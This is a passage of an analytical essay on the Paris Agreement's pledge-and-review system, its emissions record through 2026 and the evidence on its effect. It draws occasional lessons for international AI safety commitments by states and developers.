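# Pledge and review: what the Paris climate agreement's record means for international AI commitments

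## How the Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review cycle works

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the main international treaty on climate change, on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Its central aim, set out in Article 2, is to hold the rise in global average temperature to "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels while pursuing efforts to stop at 1.5 °C. As of November 2025, 195 of the 198 parties to the underlying UN climate convention had joined, according to the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions' *10 Years of the Paris Agreement* (2025). Each member writes its own climate pledge rather than being assigned a share of emission cuts, and all members accept some common reporting and review. This arrangement is usually called pledge and review. A member, whether a state or the European Union, is a "Party". In the AI examples, the word covers any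 state or company that makes a pledge.

People who work on AI governance look to this model because AI presents some of the same obstacles. The technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and the leading states and companies are reluctant to accept limits set by others. Within weeks of the Paris conference, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former president of the American Society of International Law, argued in Project Syndicate that "rolling processes" work better than fixed rules for fast-moving problems, because the problem changes before governments finish negotiating a permanent, binding deal. Partial versions of pledge and review already exist for AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These voluntary promises include publishing frameworks for severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Since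 February 2025, the OECD has run the Hiroshima reporting framework for the G7, a voluntary questionnaire in which organizations describe how they manage AI risks.

### From negotiated targets to national pledges

Pledge and review is much older than the Paris Agreement. Japan proposed it in June 1991, during the Geneva talks on a first climate convention, according to the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays (*June 23, 1991*, 2025). The talks were close to stalling that summer, and in August the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London held a workshop on the idea (All Our Yesterdays, *August 2, 1991- Pledge and Review…*, 2024).

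The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), signed in 1992, gave rich countries only a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. By 1996 ministers wanted "quantified legally-binding objectives" (Bodansky 2016, *The Paris Climate Change Agreement*). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set negotiated, legally binding targets for industrialized countries, averaging a 5 percent cut from 1990 levels, and no targets for developing countries.

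The industrialized countries that stayed in Kyoto collectively met their targets, but global emissions still rose. Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, gives several reasons. Russia complied without trying, because its industry had collapsed after communism. Canada missed its target and withdrew. The United States never ratified. Every attempt to set new targets became a fight over how to share the burden. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, add that the Kyoto targets were negotiated internationally with little input from domestic politics, and that the exemption for developing countries left China and India without limits just as their emissions were starting to rise quickly.

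The 2009 Copenhagen conference was supposed to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol but failed. In its last days, a small group of leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, drafted an accord based on voluntary pledges. Large developing countries offered to contribute without waiting for rich ones to deliver first. Falkner sees this accord as the outline of the Paris Agreement, which governments adopted six years later.

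In 2013 governments decided that each state would submit an intended pledge before the Paris conference, choosing its own format and level of ambition. Keohane and Oppenheimer explain that this worked well diplomatically because states now risked embarrassment if they submitted nothing, whereas under Kyoto they had risked it by missing a hard target. By 15 December 2015, 187 countries responsible for about 95 percent of global emissions had pledged. In exchange, negotiators left open the hardest question, how to share out the necessary cuts, and set no date for answering it.

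### One turn of the cycle

The cycle starts with the nationally determined contribution (NDC), the climate pledge that each Party writes for itself and renews every five years. *International Environmental Governance and the Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (Cahill-Webb, 2018) distinguishes unconditional NDCs from conditional ones, which depend on outside support such as finance or technology. The UNFCCC secretariat keeps all NDCs in a public registry.

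Article 4 contains the ratchet, the expectation that each Party's next NDC "will represent a progression" beyond its current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition", in light of its responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances. It doesn't quantify either phrase. Bodansky reads "progression" as stronger than a ban on backsliding, since a Party that repeats its pledge has not progressed, but notes that a change in a pledge's stringency, scope or type could satisfy it. A country whose first NDC covered only power stations could therefore progress by adding transport, without cutting power-station emissions any faster.

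**The report and its review.** Every two years a Party must submit a biennial transparency report (BTR), with looser timing for the least developed countries and small island states. Under Article 13 it must provide an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, compiled with internationally accepted methods, and the information needed to track progress toward its NDC. Technical experts then review the report, and the Party discusses its progress with other governments. These common rules for reporting and review make up the enhanced transparency framework, which Parties must run in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland point out in *Understanding Pledge and Review* that nobody in this process assesses whether the pledge was ambitious enough.

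Every five years, the Parties assess their collective progress toward the Agreement's goals in a global stocktake under Article 14. The secretariat compiles the evidence, including national reports and assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Experts then review it, and governments discuss the result. Governments can use the stocktake to establish that the world's pledges add up to too little, but they may not use it to judge whether any single country's contribution is adequate.

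Article 15 creates a **compliance committee** that is "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Slaughter, who admired the design, thought it sounded "more like a support group than a disciplinary committee". Its 12 experts meet at least twice a year throughout the cycle and cannot impose penalties. According to Raiser and colleagues, they check procedural matters, such as whether a Party submitted its NDC on time and with the right information, and make recommendations.

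The outcome of the stocktake "shall inform" Parties as they prepare their next pledges, but they do so "in a nationally determined manner". No formula divides the collective shortfall among countries.

The first full cycle ended in 2025 and was less orderly than this sequence suggests. It included three rounds of NDCs. The first stocktake ran from 2021 to 2023, but the first BTRs were not due until December 2024, so governments took stock before the new reports existed. They also wrote much of the rulebook during the cycle, adopting most of it in 2018 and the last of it in 2024.

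### What the treaty makes binding

The Paris Agreement is a binding treaty, but most of its firm duties are procedural. Whether a provision is binding often depends on its verb. "Shall" creates a legal obligation, "should" makes a recommendation, and "will" usually states an expectation. On the final day of negotiations, a "shall" in the clause on rich countries' targets nearly prevented a deal, until the French presidency declared it a typo.

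| What a Party might have to do | Wording | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC | "shall" | Binding |
| Submit a new NDC every five years | "shall" | Binding |
| Report emissions and progress | "shall" | Binding |
| Pursue domestic measures aimed at the NDC | "shall pursue" | Binding as to effort |
| Go further with each new NDC | "will" | An expectation in the text; a 2025 court opinion treats it more strictly |
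| Reach the target in the NDC | No such clause | Not binding |

The last row reflects a deliberate choice. Bodansky reports that many states strongly opposed an "obligation to achieve" their NDCs, and Falkner concluded in 2016 that a country that failed to carry out its own plan would not breach international law.

That conclusion now needs some qualification. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (2025), the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. It treats the duty to prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC as an obligation of result, so a state that fails to do so is in breach. The duty to pursue domestic measures is an obligation of conduct, which requires due diligence and best efforts. The court explained that a state breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them and still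 falls short.

The court also found that Parties have only limited discretion over what goes into an NDC. According to the American Society of International Law's summary, successive NDCs must become more ambitious and together be capable of achieving the temperature goal. An advisory opinion does not bind states in the way a judgment does. Missing a target is still not in itself a breach, although a government's failure to make a serious attempt to meet it might be evidence of one.

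### Two gaps

The system can fall short in two ways. Parties may fail to meet their pledges, or the pledges may be too small even if met. The *implementation gap* is the difference between the emissions expected under current policies and those expected if Parties met their pledges. The *emissions gap* is the difference between emissions with every pledge met and emissions consistent with the temperature goal.

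Suppose that current policies lead to 57 units of emissions in some future year, that the pledges would bring this down to 53, and that the goal needs 40. The implementation gap is 4 and the emissions gap is 13. The table starts from this invented case and changes one number at a time.

| Case | Policies | Pledges | Goal | Implementation gap | Emissions gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 57 | 53 | 40 | 4 | 13 |
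| Policies improve | 55 | 53 | 40 | 2 | 13 |
| Pledges weaken | 57 | 55 | 40 | 2 | 15 |
| Pledges strengthen | 57 | 48 | 40 | 9 | 8 |

The implementation gap halves in the second case because governments have done more to cut emissions, and in the third because they have weakened their pledges. The gap also shrinks if a large emitter leaves the Agreement and analysts stop counting its pledge. In the last case the gap more than doubles because governments have promised more, which may be good news or an empty promise, depending on what their policies do next. A change in the gap therefore means little until one knows whether projected emissions or pledged emissions changed.

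### Why review might raise the next pledge

Nothing in this cycle can force a government to cut emissions. Instead, the design relies on reports that show what each Party has done. In theory, these reports put pressure on Parties that are falling behind and give the others some confidence that they are not acting alone, and both effects make governments willing to pledge more the next time.

Other governments can press a country that has fallen behind on its pledge, and so can campaigners and journalists, often within that country. Keohane and Oppenheimer give most weight to domestic pressure. They describe a "two-level game", in which groups that want climate action use an international pledge as leverage over their own government. They cite human rights treaties as a precedent. States often break these treaties and nobody can enforce them, but local activists sometimes find them useful.

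Trust matters because a stable climate is a public good. Countries that do nothing enjoy it too, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. In trade, a government can respond to a broken promise by withdrawing a benefit from the offender, but it cannot withhold a stable climate. There is also a commercial worry, described in *The Structure of the Climate Debate* (Tol, 2016), that business will move abroad if one country raises its energy prices and its trading partners do not. Acting is less risky for a government when it has credible evidence that other countries are acting too.

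The cycle depends on reports that outsiders can check. Keohane and Oppenheimer expected that without transparency, governments would renege unobserved and issue misleading statements. Falkner warned that even with good information, reviews might reduce trust and ambition by exposing wide gaps between pledges and action. Shaming does not always change a government's behavior either. The United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 and Canada left it in 2012, despite international protest.

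Evidence from before Paris had run a full cycle gave the theory only partial support. Raiser and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) in which reviewing voluntary pledges affected the targets players announced, but often without a matching change in their contributions. Their own synthesis of research on five other review systems, in trade, monetary policy, labor and human rights, found that review by itself gives states few incentives to change policy significantly, and that political context matters more. They concluded that the Paris reviews alone were unlikely to deliver the ratchet.

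If pledges rise but the parties' behavior stays the same, the commitments and reviews become *governance theater*, which gives only the appearance of control. Keohane and Oppenheimer described this danger in 2016 in a pessimistic scenario where governments use the agreement as cover for business as usual, with poorer countries pretending to fight climate change and rich ones pretending to pay them for it. Such a system could still produce NDCs on time, tidy reports and a stocktake every five years. An observer has to look at policies and emissions to distinguish it from a system that works.

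## What countries pledged and what they emitted

Emissions have grown about half as fast since the Paris Agreement as they did before it, but by 2025 they had not clearly started to fall. Even if governments met every pledge for 2035, emissions would still be far above the level the agreement's temperature goal requires. The standard source for these figures is the *Emissions Gap Report*, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes each autumn. Its headline numbers changed considerably between the 2025 and 2026 editions, mostly for reasons unrelated to what governments did about emissions that year. UNEP removed the United States from the pledge totals, revised its estimates of past emissions and replaced its benchmark for 1.5 °C.

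### Emissions before and after 2015

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of carbon dioxide (CO2) in 2025, plus or minus 5.5 Gt. This total, which includes methane and other gases, comes from UNEP's summary of its October 2026 report, as reproduced on the blog Desdemona Despair (2026).

Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015, and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 5 Gt higher in 2025. The slowdown is large, but these figures don't show whether the Agreement caused it. Slower growth doesn't stop warming, though. In UNEP's 1.5 °C scenario, temperatures peak only around the time net CO2 emissions reach zero, in about 2050.

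UNEP's preliminary estimate for 2025 is about 0.1 Gt below the one for 2024, but UNEP considers it too soon to say that emissions have peaked or levelled off. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4 and 1.1 percent, but that a drop in emissions from land use slightly more than offset the rise. Part of that drop came from a quieter wildfire season after an exceptionally active one in 2024, so it is weak evidence of better policy. The research group Climate Action Tracker is a little more hopeful. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) suggests that emissions could be about to peak, and notes that clean electricity met all additional demand in 2025.

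The global total combines very different national records. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 Gt, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 Gt, four times as much.

The countries with the largest increases in emissions can change from year to year. In 2024 China and India had the biggest absolute increases, and the European Union was the only large economy whose emissions fell, according to Outlook India's *UNEP Warns World Still 'Off Track'*. In 2025 the United States had the biggest increase by far, at 0.133 Gt. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) quotes UNEP as attributing the increase to growing electricity demand and a rebound in coal power. The other top 20 economies either cut their carbon pollution or slowed its growth.

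UNEP also revises its estimates for past years, so figures from different editions of the report are not directly comparable. In its 2025 edition, UNEP put 2024 emissions at 57.7 Gt. The 2026 edition implies about 58.5 Gt, a revision several times larger than the estimated change in emissions between 2024 and 2025. Comparing the older edition's 57.7 Gt for 2024 with the newer edition's 58.4 Gt for 2025 would suggest a rise of 0.7 Gt, but UNEP estimates that emissions fell slightly.

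### What the pledges would achieve by 2035

UNEP estimates that the new NDCs, if governments delivered them in full, would cut global emissions to 11 to 15 percent below 2025 levels by 2035. It compares this with two scenarios. In the first, called "below 2 °C", warming has a 66 percent chance of peaking at or below 1.9 °C. The second is the lowest path back to 1.5 °C that UNEP considers still available. On this path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and has about a 50 percent chance of returning to 1.5 °C or less by 2100. Climate researchers call a temporary rise above 1.5 °C "overshoot".

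| | Change by 2030, from 2025 | Change by 2035, from 2025 | Emissions gap in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New NDCs, fully delivered | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% | n/a |
| Below 2 °C scenario | −11% | −24% | 6 Gt |
| Lowest-overshoot 1.5 °C scenario | −18% | −45% | 16 Gt |

The pledges for 2035 therefore amount to roughly half of the cut needed for 2 °C, and between a quarter and a third of the cut needed for 1.5 °C. The gaps in the last column would be larger if countries delivered only their unconditional NDCs.

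Gaps calculated from the percentages differ slightly from the published ones. A 15 percent cut from 58.4 Gt leaves 49.6 Gt and a 45 percent cut leaves 32.1 Gt, a gap of 17.5 Gt rather than the published 16 Gt. They probably differ because the percentages are rounded and summarize wide ranges (30 to 60 percent for the 45 percent figure). The published gaps are the better ones to use.

A week after UNEP's report, the UN climate secretariat published its own analysis of the pledges. It found that countries' NDCs would cut emissions by only 6 percent by 2035, or 9 percent with the conditional targets, according to the AFP story *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (Muser Press, 2026). The two estimates are closer than they look because the secretariat measures from 2019 and UNEP from 2025, when emissions were higher. The same level in 2035 therefore counts as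 a larger cut in UNEP's report. The secretariat's analysis is also limited to 154 countries with 71 percent of global emissions. The "tenth" in the headline is 6 percent divided by the 60 percent cut that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had calculated for 1.5 °C, a stricter requirement than UNEP's new scenario.

A year earlier, the secretariat had expected a larger cut, 10 percent. At the time, many countries had not yet submitted their pledges, so it modeled the missing ones, and it still included the United States. The fall from 10 to 6 percent is therefore weak evidence that governments in general lowered their ambitions.

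PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, made a third estimate in June 2026 in *The new NDCs for 2035*, which covers the 104 pledges with 2035 targets that had arrived by the end of March. It estimates that the unconditional pledges would cut emissions by 8 to 9 percent from 2019 levels, or 11 to 12 percent with the conditional ones included. PBL also found that the emissions gap is larger for 2035 than for 2030. Emissions on the required path fall steeply every year, so a country can pledge more than it did last time, as expected under the ratchet, and still end up further behind that path.

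PBL also compared the new pledges of 14 G20 members with several ways of dividing up the global effort, some based on cost and others on principles of fairness. Only five of the pledges were in line with any of the possible shares for 1.5 °C, but almost all were in line with at least one share for 2 °C. Yet the world's pledges together miss the 2 °C scenario by 6 Gt. Countries outside the G20 may explain part of this gap. But a gap can also arise if each country chooses the division of effort that suits it best, because every pledge can then be adequate by some standard while the total remains inadequate.

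### Whether the G20 is keeping its pledges

UNEP measures the implementation gap for the G20 because the group's members, excluding the African Union, produce 76 percent of global emissions. According to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, UNEP estimated in its 2025 report that existing policies would leave their 2030 emissions about 2 Gt above their combined pledges, or as much as 4 Gt above on a stricter count.

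The two numbers differ because some members have set targets so weak that they will beat them without doing anything new. A simple sum subtracts their surplus from the other members' shortfall. If one country is on course to miss its target by 4 Gt and another to beat its own by 2 Gt, the sum is a gap of 2 Gt, although the first country is still on course to miss by 4 Gt. The stricter count leaves out the surplus, so it is the better measure of whether countries are keeping their promises.

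Seven G20 members were likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets with the policies they already had, and nine were off track or uncertain, according to Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*. Rogelj (2026), a lead author of the 2026 report, wrote in posts about it that countries on track typically have unambitious targets, which allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. A high success rate can therefore mean that the targets were easy.

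The implementation gap for the G20 as a whole was widening in 2025, according to Greentech Lead's news summary of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. A few members had narrowed their own gaps significantly and now have their 2030 targets within reach. No G20 member had strengthened its 2030 target, so tougher targets cannot explain the group's wider gap.

Three countries show how differently the gap can behave:

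- **China's** projected emissions improved. UNEP expected them to peak around 2025 and then fall by as much as 1.4 Gt by 2030, mainly because the country is building renewable energy so quickly. This is the kind of change a pledge system hopes to see, whether or not the pledge had anything to do with it.
- **The United States** went the other way. Its projected emissions rose by about 1 Gt after the federal government rolled back climate policies, while its pledge stayed where it was. Its implementation gap widened through a change in policy.
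- **Brazil** made one of the largest contributions to the new G20 pledges for 2035, measured by how far they would bring emissions below current trends. That opens up a large gap between its pledge and its policies, which only new policies can close.

Little had improved by 2026. According to a study covered in June by Carbon Pulse's *G20 emissions progress paints "sobering picture" for 2030 targets* (2026), most of the G20 members assessed must cut emissions faster to meet their 2030 targets, and several major economies need to more than double their recent pace. In October, Rogelj wrote that many countries still needed stronger policies to meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges.

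The G20 total will be harder to interpret from 2026 on because the United States has left the Agreement. If analysts drop the US pledge, the US shortfall will disappear from the total. A fair comparison with the 2 to 4 Gt in the 2025 report has to include the same countries.

### Why the warming projections changed

Each year UNEP estimates how much the world would warm this century if current policies continued, and how much if countries met their NDCs and then kept up a similar effort. In 2015, shortly before the Paris conference, it estimated that the pledges made by then would lead to about 3 to 3.5 °C of warming, and its later estimates are lower.

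| UNEP report | Current policies | NDCs fully delivered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–2.8 °C | 0.3–0.5 °C |
| 2025 | 2.8 °C | 2.3–2.5 °C | 0.3–0.5 °C |
| 2026 | 2.8 °C | 2.6 °C | 0.2 °C |

Under current policies, warming has a 66 percent chance of staying below 2.8 °C, which leaves about a one in three chance that it will be higher. The article *Emissions Gap Report 2026* (Jendrischik, 2026) puts the chance of more than 3.4 °C at 10 percent. Temperatures would also keep rising after 2100 under these policies.

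Projected warming under countries' pledges fell by 0.3 °C between 2024 and 2025, coinciding with a new round of pledges (NDCs), but UNEP concluded that the new NDCs had "barely moved the needle". According to the abstract of UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), changes in method accounted for 0.1 °C of the improvement, and the coming US withdrawal would cancel another 0.1 °C. That left about 0.1 °C for everything else.

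In 2026 the pledge figure went back up to 2.6 °C. UNEP, quoted by Borenstein, attributed the increase to the formal withdrawal of the United States and revised estimates of historical emissions. Borenstein puts the increase at about 0.1 °C, which is consistent with measuring it from the top of the 2025 range. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, attributed about 0.1 °C of warming by the end of the century to the US policy change, so on this comparison the US could account for most or all of the increase. The remaining countries had little effect in either direction. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, whose researchers worked on the report, calls the difference made by new NDCs "negligible" in *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026).

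The policy figure did not move despite the large changes in US policy, probably because UNEP had already included the rollbacks in its 2025 projections, which is where the extra 1 Gt of US emissions appeared. The US pledge, however, remained in place until the country formally left the Agreement. Leaving removed a pledge that US policies were no longer on course to meet, which changed the pledge figure but not projected emissions under current policies.

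The last column of the table shows that the implementation gap, expressed as the difference in degrees between policies and pledges, shrank from 0.3–0.5 °C to 0.2 °C. No country had to improve its policies for the gap to shrink. This is a real example of the "pledges weaken" case in the earlier table of invented numbers.

**A second set of projections**

Climate Action Tracker's own projections help check this reading. In November 2026 it projected 2.7 °C of warming under current policies, slightly above the 2.6 °C it had projected from 2021 to 2024. It attributed the increase mostly to updated historical data and refined projections, not to major new policies. If countries met all their 2030 and 2035 targets, it projected 2.6 °C, the same as before. It concluded that collective action had "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with good and bad developments cancelling each other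 out.

The group and UNEP reported opposite trends in 2026, partly because the group had taken the US withdrawal into account a year earlier. The group's projection based on NDCs and long-term targets therefore got worse in 2025, then improved slightly in 2026, from 2.2 to 2.1 °C. UNEP's comparable figure, which adds net-zero targets to the NDCs, got worse in 2026 and is also 2.1 °C.

Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the US pledges adds 0.06 to 0.07 °C of warming, and says this is in line with UNEP's figure. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because UNEP used Climate Action Tracker's data. Neither estimate includes any effect on other governments. Johan Rockström of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research told Borenstein that the true US effect is probably larger, since other countries do less when the largest historical emitter does little. If he is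 right, some of the damage will appear later as weak pledges from countries that stayed in the agreement.

### How a new benchmark made the gap smaller

The emissions gap changed the most between the two reports. In 2025 UNEP put the gap for 2035 at 23 Gt for 1.5 °C and 12 Gt for 2 °C, according to Global Issues' *Deliver Emission Cuts, or Risk Locking the World Into 'Catastrophic Warming'* (2025). In 2026 the figures were 16 Gt and 6 Gt. The reported gap shrank by almost a third for 1.5 °C and by half for 2 °C in a year when the world lost a major emitter's pledge and the remaining countries added very little.

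UNEP used to measure the pledges against 1.5 °C paths that researchers developed between 2015 and 2020. Those paths assumed that emissions would begin to fall in about 2020, but emissions kept rising. The target of cutting emissions to 43 percent below 2019 levels by 2030 comes from these paths, and Jendrischik notes that emissions are now almost 80 percent above that level. To reach it, the world would have to cut its emissions by about 44 percent in five years. UNEP concluded that holding warming to 1.5 °C with no more than 0.1 °C of overshoot was no longer possible, and switched to paths in which strong action starts in 2025.

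| | Old 1.5 °C benchmark | New 1.5 °C benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions start to fall | About 2020 | 2025 |
| Peak warming | About 1.6 °C | 1.7–1.8 °C |
| Average cut required each year | 5.0% (from 2019) | 5.7% (from 2025) |
| Gap in 2035 if NDCs are delivered | 25 Gt | 16 Gt |

The new path allows higher emissions in 2035 than the old one, but it requires faster cuts every year because it starts later and from a higher level. A 45 percent cut from 58.4 Gt leaves about 32 Gt in 2035, roughly the level the old path would have reached in 2030.

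In the scenario, the delay raises peak warming by 0.1 to 0.2 °C. To bring temperatures back down by 2100, people would also have to remove about 320 Gt of CO2 from the atmosphere over the century and store it permanently. That equals about eight years of CO2 emissions at the current rate, and UNEP considers it uncertain whether this can be done.

Against the old path, the gap in 2026 would have been 25 Gt, compared with 23 Gt the year before. This comparison is approximate, because UNEP also revised other data and the two figures may not treat conditional pledges identically. It is still a much fairer comparison than 23 with 16, and it suggests that the gap grew. The same caution applies to the 2 °C figure, because UNEP also updated that scenario so that cuts begin in 2025. Rogelj said the smaller gap "is NOT a sign of progress", because the benchmark had worsened.

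UNEP had good reasons to make the change. A benchmark that nobody can meet doesn't help governments decide what to do next, and keeping it would have implied that the old goal was still within reach. UNEP had also prepared readers for the switch. IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* (2025) describes a scenario in UNEP's 2025 report with cuts of 26 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2035, compared with 2019. In 2026, UNEP printed the old and new benchmarks on the same chart, together with the 25 Gt gap, so readers can see how much of the apparent improvement came from the switch.

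UNEP may have to reset the path again. It warns that the new one will also slip out of reach unless strong action begins in 2025, and that every five years of emissions at the current level add about 0.1 °C to peak warming. If reviewers keep moving the starting point to the present, they can report a manageable gap each time while the eventual outcome gets worse. Each revision may be scientifically justified and still spare governments the consequences of missing the previous path.

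The same thing could happen in an AI agreement. If parties pledged to keep some measure of risk below a threshold, and reviewers raised the threshold after several developers had passed it, the reported shortfall would shrink even though the risk had not fallen. To prevent this, the agreement could require reviewers to also publish each new result against the previous threshold and for the same group of parties. Any change in that result would then come from the parties' pledges, their conduct or better data about them.

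## Whether the Agreement caused the improvement

Emissions have grown more slowly since 2015, and projections of future warming have come down. To know how much of this is due to the Paris Agreement, we would need to know what emissions would have been without it. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) points out that nobody will ever observe this counterfactual. Any claim about what the Agreement achieved therefore depends on an assumption about it.

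The answer depends heavily on that assumption. Measured against the earlier growth in total emissions, the difference in 2025 is the 5 Gt already mentioned, or about 9 percent. *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2025) instead uses carbon intensity, the CO2 released per unit of economic output. Carbon intensity fell by 1.1 percent a year before the Agreement and 3.1 percent a year afterwards, according to the University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough to offset economic* (2025). Altiorem's summary of the paper puts the total drop in intensity at 25 percent, but CO2 emissions still rose by 5.6 percent because the world economy grew.

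Those two figures imply that the economy grew by about 41 percent. If carbon intensity had kept improving at the old rate during that growth, CO2 emissions would have risen by about 27 percent over nine years and would now be about a fifth higher than they are. The two comparisons differ mainly in which trend they extend, although the first covers all greenhouse gases and the second only CO2. Both measure how much changed after 2015, but neither can separate the treaty's effect from that of cheaper solar panels.

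Economists usually deal with this problem by finding a control group. In a *difference-in-differences* study, they compare how emissions changed over the same period in countries that joined a treaty and countries that did not. *The Effect of the Paris Agreement on Carbon Emissions* (Paulin, 2025), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, is presented as the first study to apply this design to Paris. Because almost every country joined the Agreement, Paulin checked the results by using countries that had not yet joined as controls for those that had. But a late joiner stops being a control as soon as it joins, so the method mostly picks up effects that appear quickly. Many late joiners had also submitted pledges before the conference, so the process had already affected them. Researchers still disagree about whether Kyoto cut emissions, even though it set targets for only some countries and so left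 more countries to use as controls.

An AI agreement that all the leading developers joined at once would be just as hard to evaluate. Its designers could make evaluation easier by asking each party to publish its existing plans before it signs.

### The case that Paris helped

Supporters of the Agreement often point out that projected warming under current policies was close to 4 °C before Paris and is now below 3 °C. They argue that a treaty without penalties could have contributed to this because a government that must submit a pledge has to find out where its emissions come from, choose a target and make a ministry responsible for meeting it. Raiser and colleagues cite Höhne and others (2018), who argued that writing NDCs had stimulated national climate policymaking in this way.

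The political scientist Thomas Hale has a broader theory, which he calls "catalytic cooperation". He argues that some countries are willing to go first, whereas the usual account of climate politics has every country waiting for the others. In his view, flexible pledges let these countries start without a global deal on who does what. Their experience then makes it easier for others to follow, for example by showing which policies work. Repeated pledges also establish a norm and strengthen domestic groups that want more action. On this view, weak pledges in the first round are not a great concern as long as later ones are stronger. By that standard the latest round is disappointing, since UNEP found that the new NDCs barely changed projected warming.

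In the 2025 survey described in *The added value of the Paris Agreement*, the OECD asked people involved in climate policy to imagine a world without the Agreement. Respondents rated how much they agreed with various statements, and the OECD converted their ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Government policymakers gave 84 to the statement that cutting emissions was a priority in their own country in 2024, and 51 when imagining a world without the Agreement. Experts outside government, who rated international policy, gave 65 and 45.

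The experts had given the priority of climate policy a score of 63 for 2015. They thought it had hardly risen since then, but that it would have fallen without the Agreement. If they are right, a comparison of the years before and after 2015 would miss most of the benefit. But respondents can only guess what would have happened, and officials who work on climate policy have some reason to think well of the treaty they work under. Even so, OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years* reports that respondents were less confident about the Agreement's effect on actual emissions than about its effect on targets.

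### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that the old forecasts were too pessimistic. The UN climate secretariat has published a chart in which emissions were heading steeply upwards before Paris and now appear set to peak and decline. The secretariat credits policies under the Agreement with the difference. *Reassessing the World's Climate Victories*, a critique from the free-market think tank the American Enterprise Institute, attributes it to the earlier forecast. If that forecast was too high, part of the fall in projected warming is a correction of a mistake.

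China's pledge, for example, changed nothing and only recorded a slowdown in coal use that had already happened, according to *Why Pledge-and-Review Doesn't Work*, a web page that argues for a global carbon price. The page reports that China accounted for 89 percent of the growth in world coal use between 1990 and 2011, and forecasters assumed that growth would continue. By 2014, however, China's coal use had almost stopped growing, which the page attributes to smog. China then wrote the slowdown into its pledge, so analysts who compared the pledge with the older forecasts saw a large improvement.

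This is a serious problem for inferring cause from the pledges, because any government can promise what it already expects to happen. But China's emissions kept growing after 2014, so the slower growth of global emissions since then needs other explanations as well.

Cheap clean energy is probably the most important of them. Solar and wind power were getting cheaper long before 2015, and a government or company that builds them to save money doesn't need a treaty. E&E News' *The Paris Agreement at 10* describes rapid growth in clean power over the decade, although renewables still supply less than half of the world's electricity. The effects of falling prices and the Agreement are hard to separate. Falling prices made it easier to pledge more, and pledges may have persuaded investors that demand would last, which would have brought prices down further. Nobody has a good estimate of how much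 of the price fall the pledges caused.

### What national policies achieved

The effects of national climate policies are easier to measure than the effect of the Agreement itself, because governments adopted the policies at different times and in different combinations. If Paris reduced emissions, much of the reduction must have come through these policies.

Stechemesser et al. (2024, *Science*) examined about 1,500 policies from two decades in 41 countries, which together produced 81 percent of global emissions in 2019. They searched for sudden falls in emissions that a comparison with other countries could not explain, and checked which policies had come into force at the time. They found only 63 successful interventions with large effects, and Energy Monitor gives the combined reduction as 0.6 to 1.8 Gt of CO2. Because the method relies on sudden falls, it is likely to miss policies that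 work gradually.

A 2026 study in *Nature Communications* found a larger effect. It estimated that more than 3,900 policies adopted since 2000 in 43 economies together prevented more than 3 Gt of CO2 emissions in 2022, according to the Tyndall Centre's *Climate policies are cutting carbon, new study shows*. That is about 8 percent of a year's global CO2 emissions. Countries with stricter policies cut their emissions faster. The study also found that policies worked better where the government had a long-term emissions target, which is some support for the idea that pledges matter.

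These are estimates of the effect of policy, and the Paris Agreement caused only part of that effect. Many of the policies date from before 2015, and governments would have adopted some of the later ones anyway. The 3 Gt is therefore a rough upper limit on what the Agreement had achieved through national policy in those economies by 2022. It excludes any effect the Agreement had on technology prices or on the rest of the world.

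### Whether review makes people contribute more

Historical data cannot isolate the treaty's effect, so some researchers have tested its mechanism in the laboratory, where they can run the same game with and without review. Barrett and Dannenberg did this with 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of five.

Each player received 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1.00 each, and could contribute any number of them to a common pool. Black chips represented cheap emission cuts and red chips expensive ones. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" was certain and each player lost €20. Above 50, the risk fell linearly to zero at 100. The group had only 25 black chips, so it could not reduce the risk without contributing red ones.

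Above the threshold, each extra chip contributed lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, which is worth €0.40 to each player. A player who contributes a red chip loses €1.00 and gets back €0.45, including the €0.05 payment, while the group as a whole gains €2.25. Each player therefore does better by keeping the red chips, even though everyone would be better off if all of them contributed.
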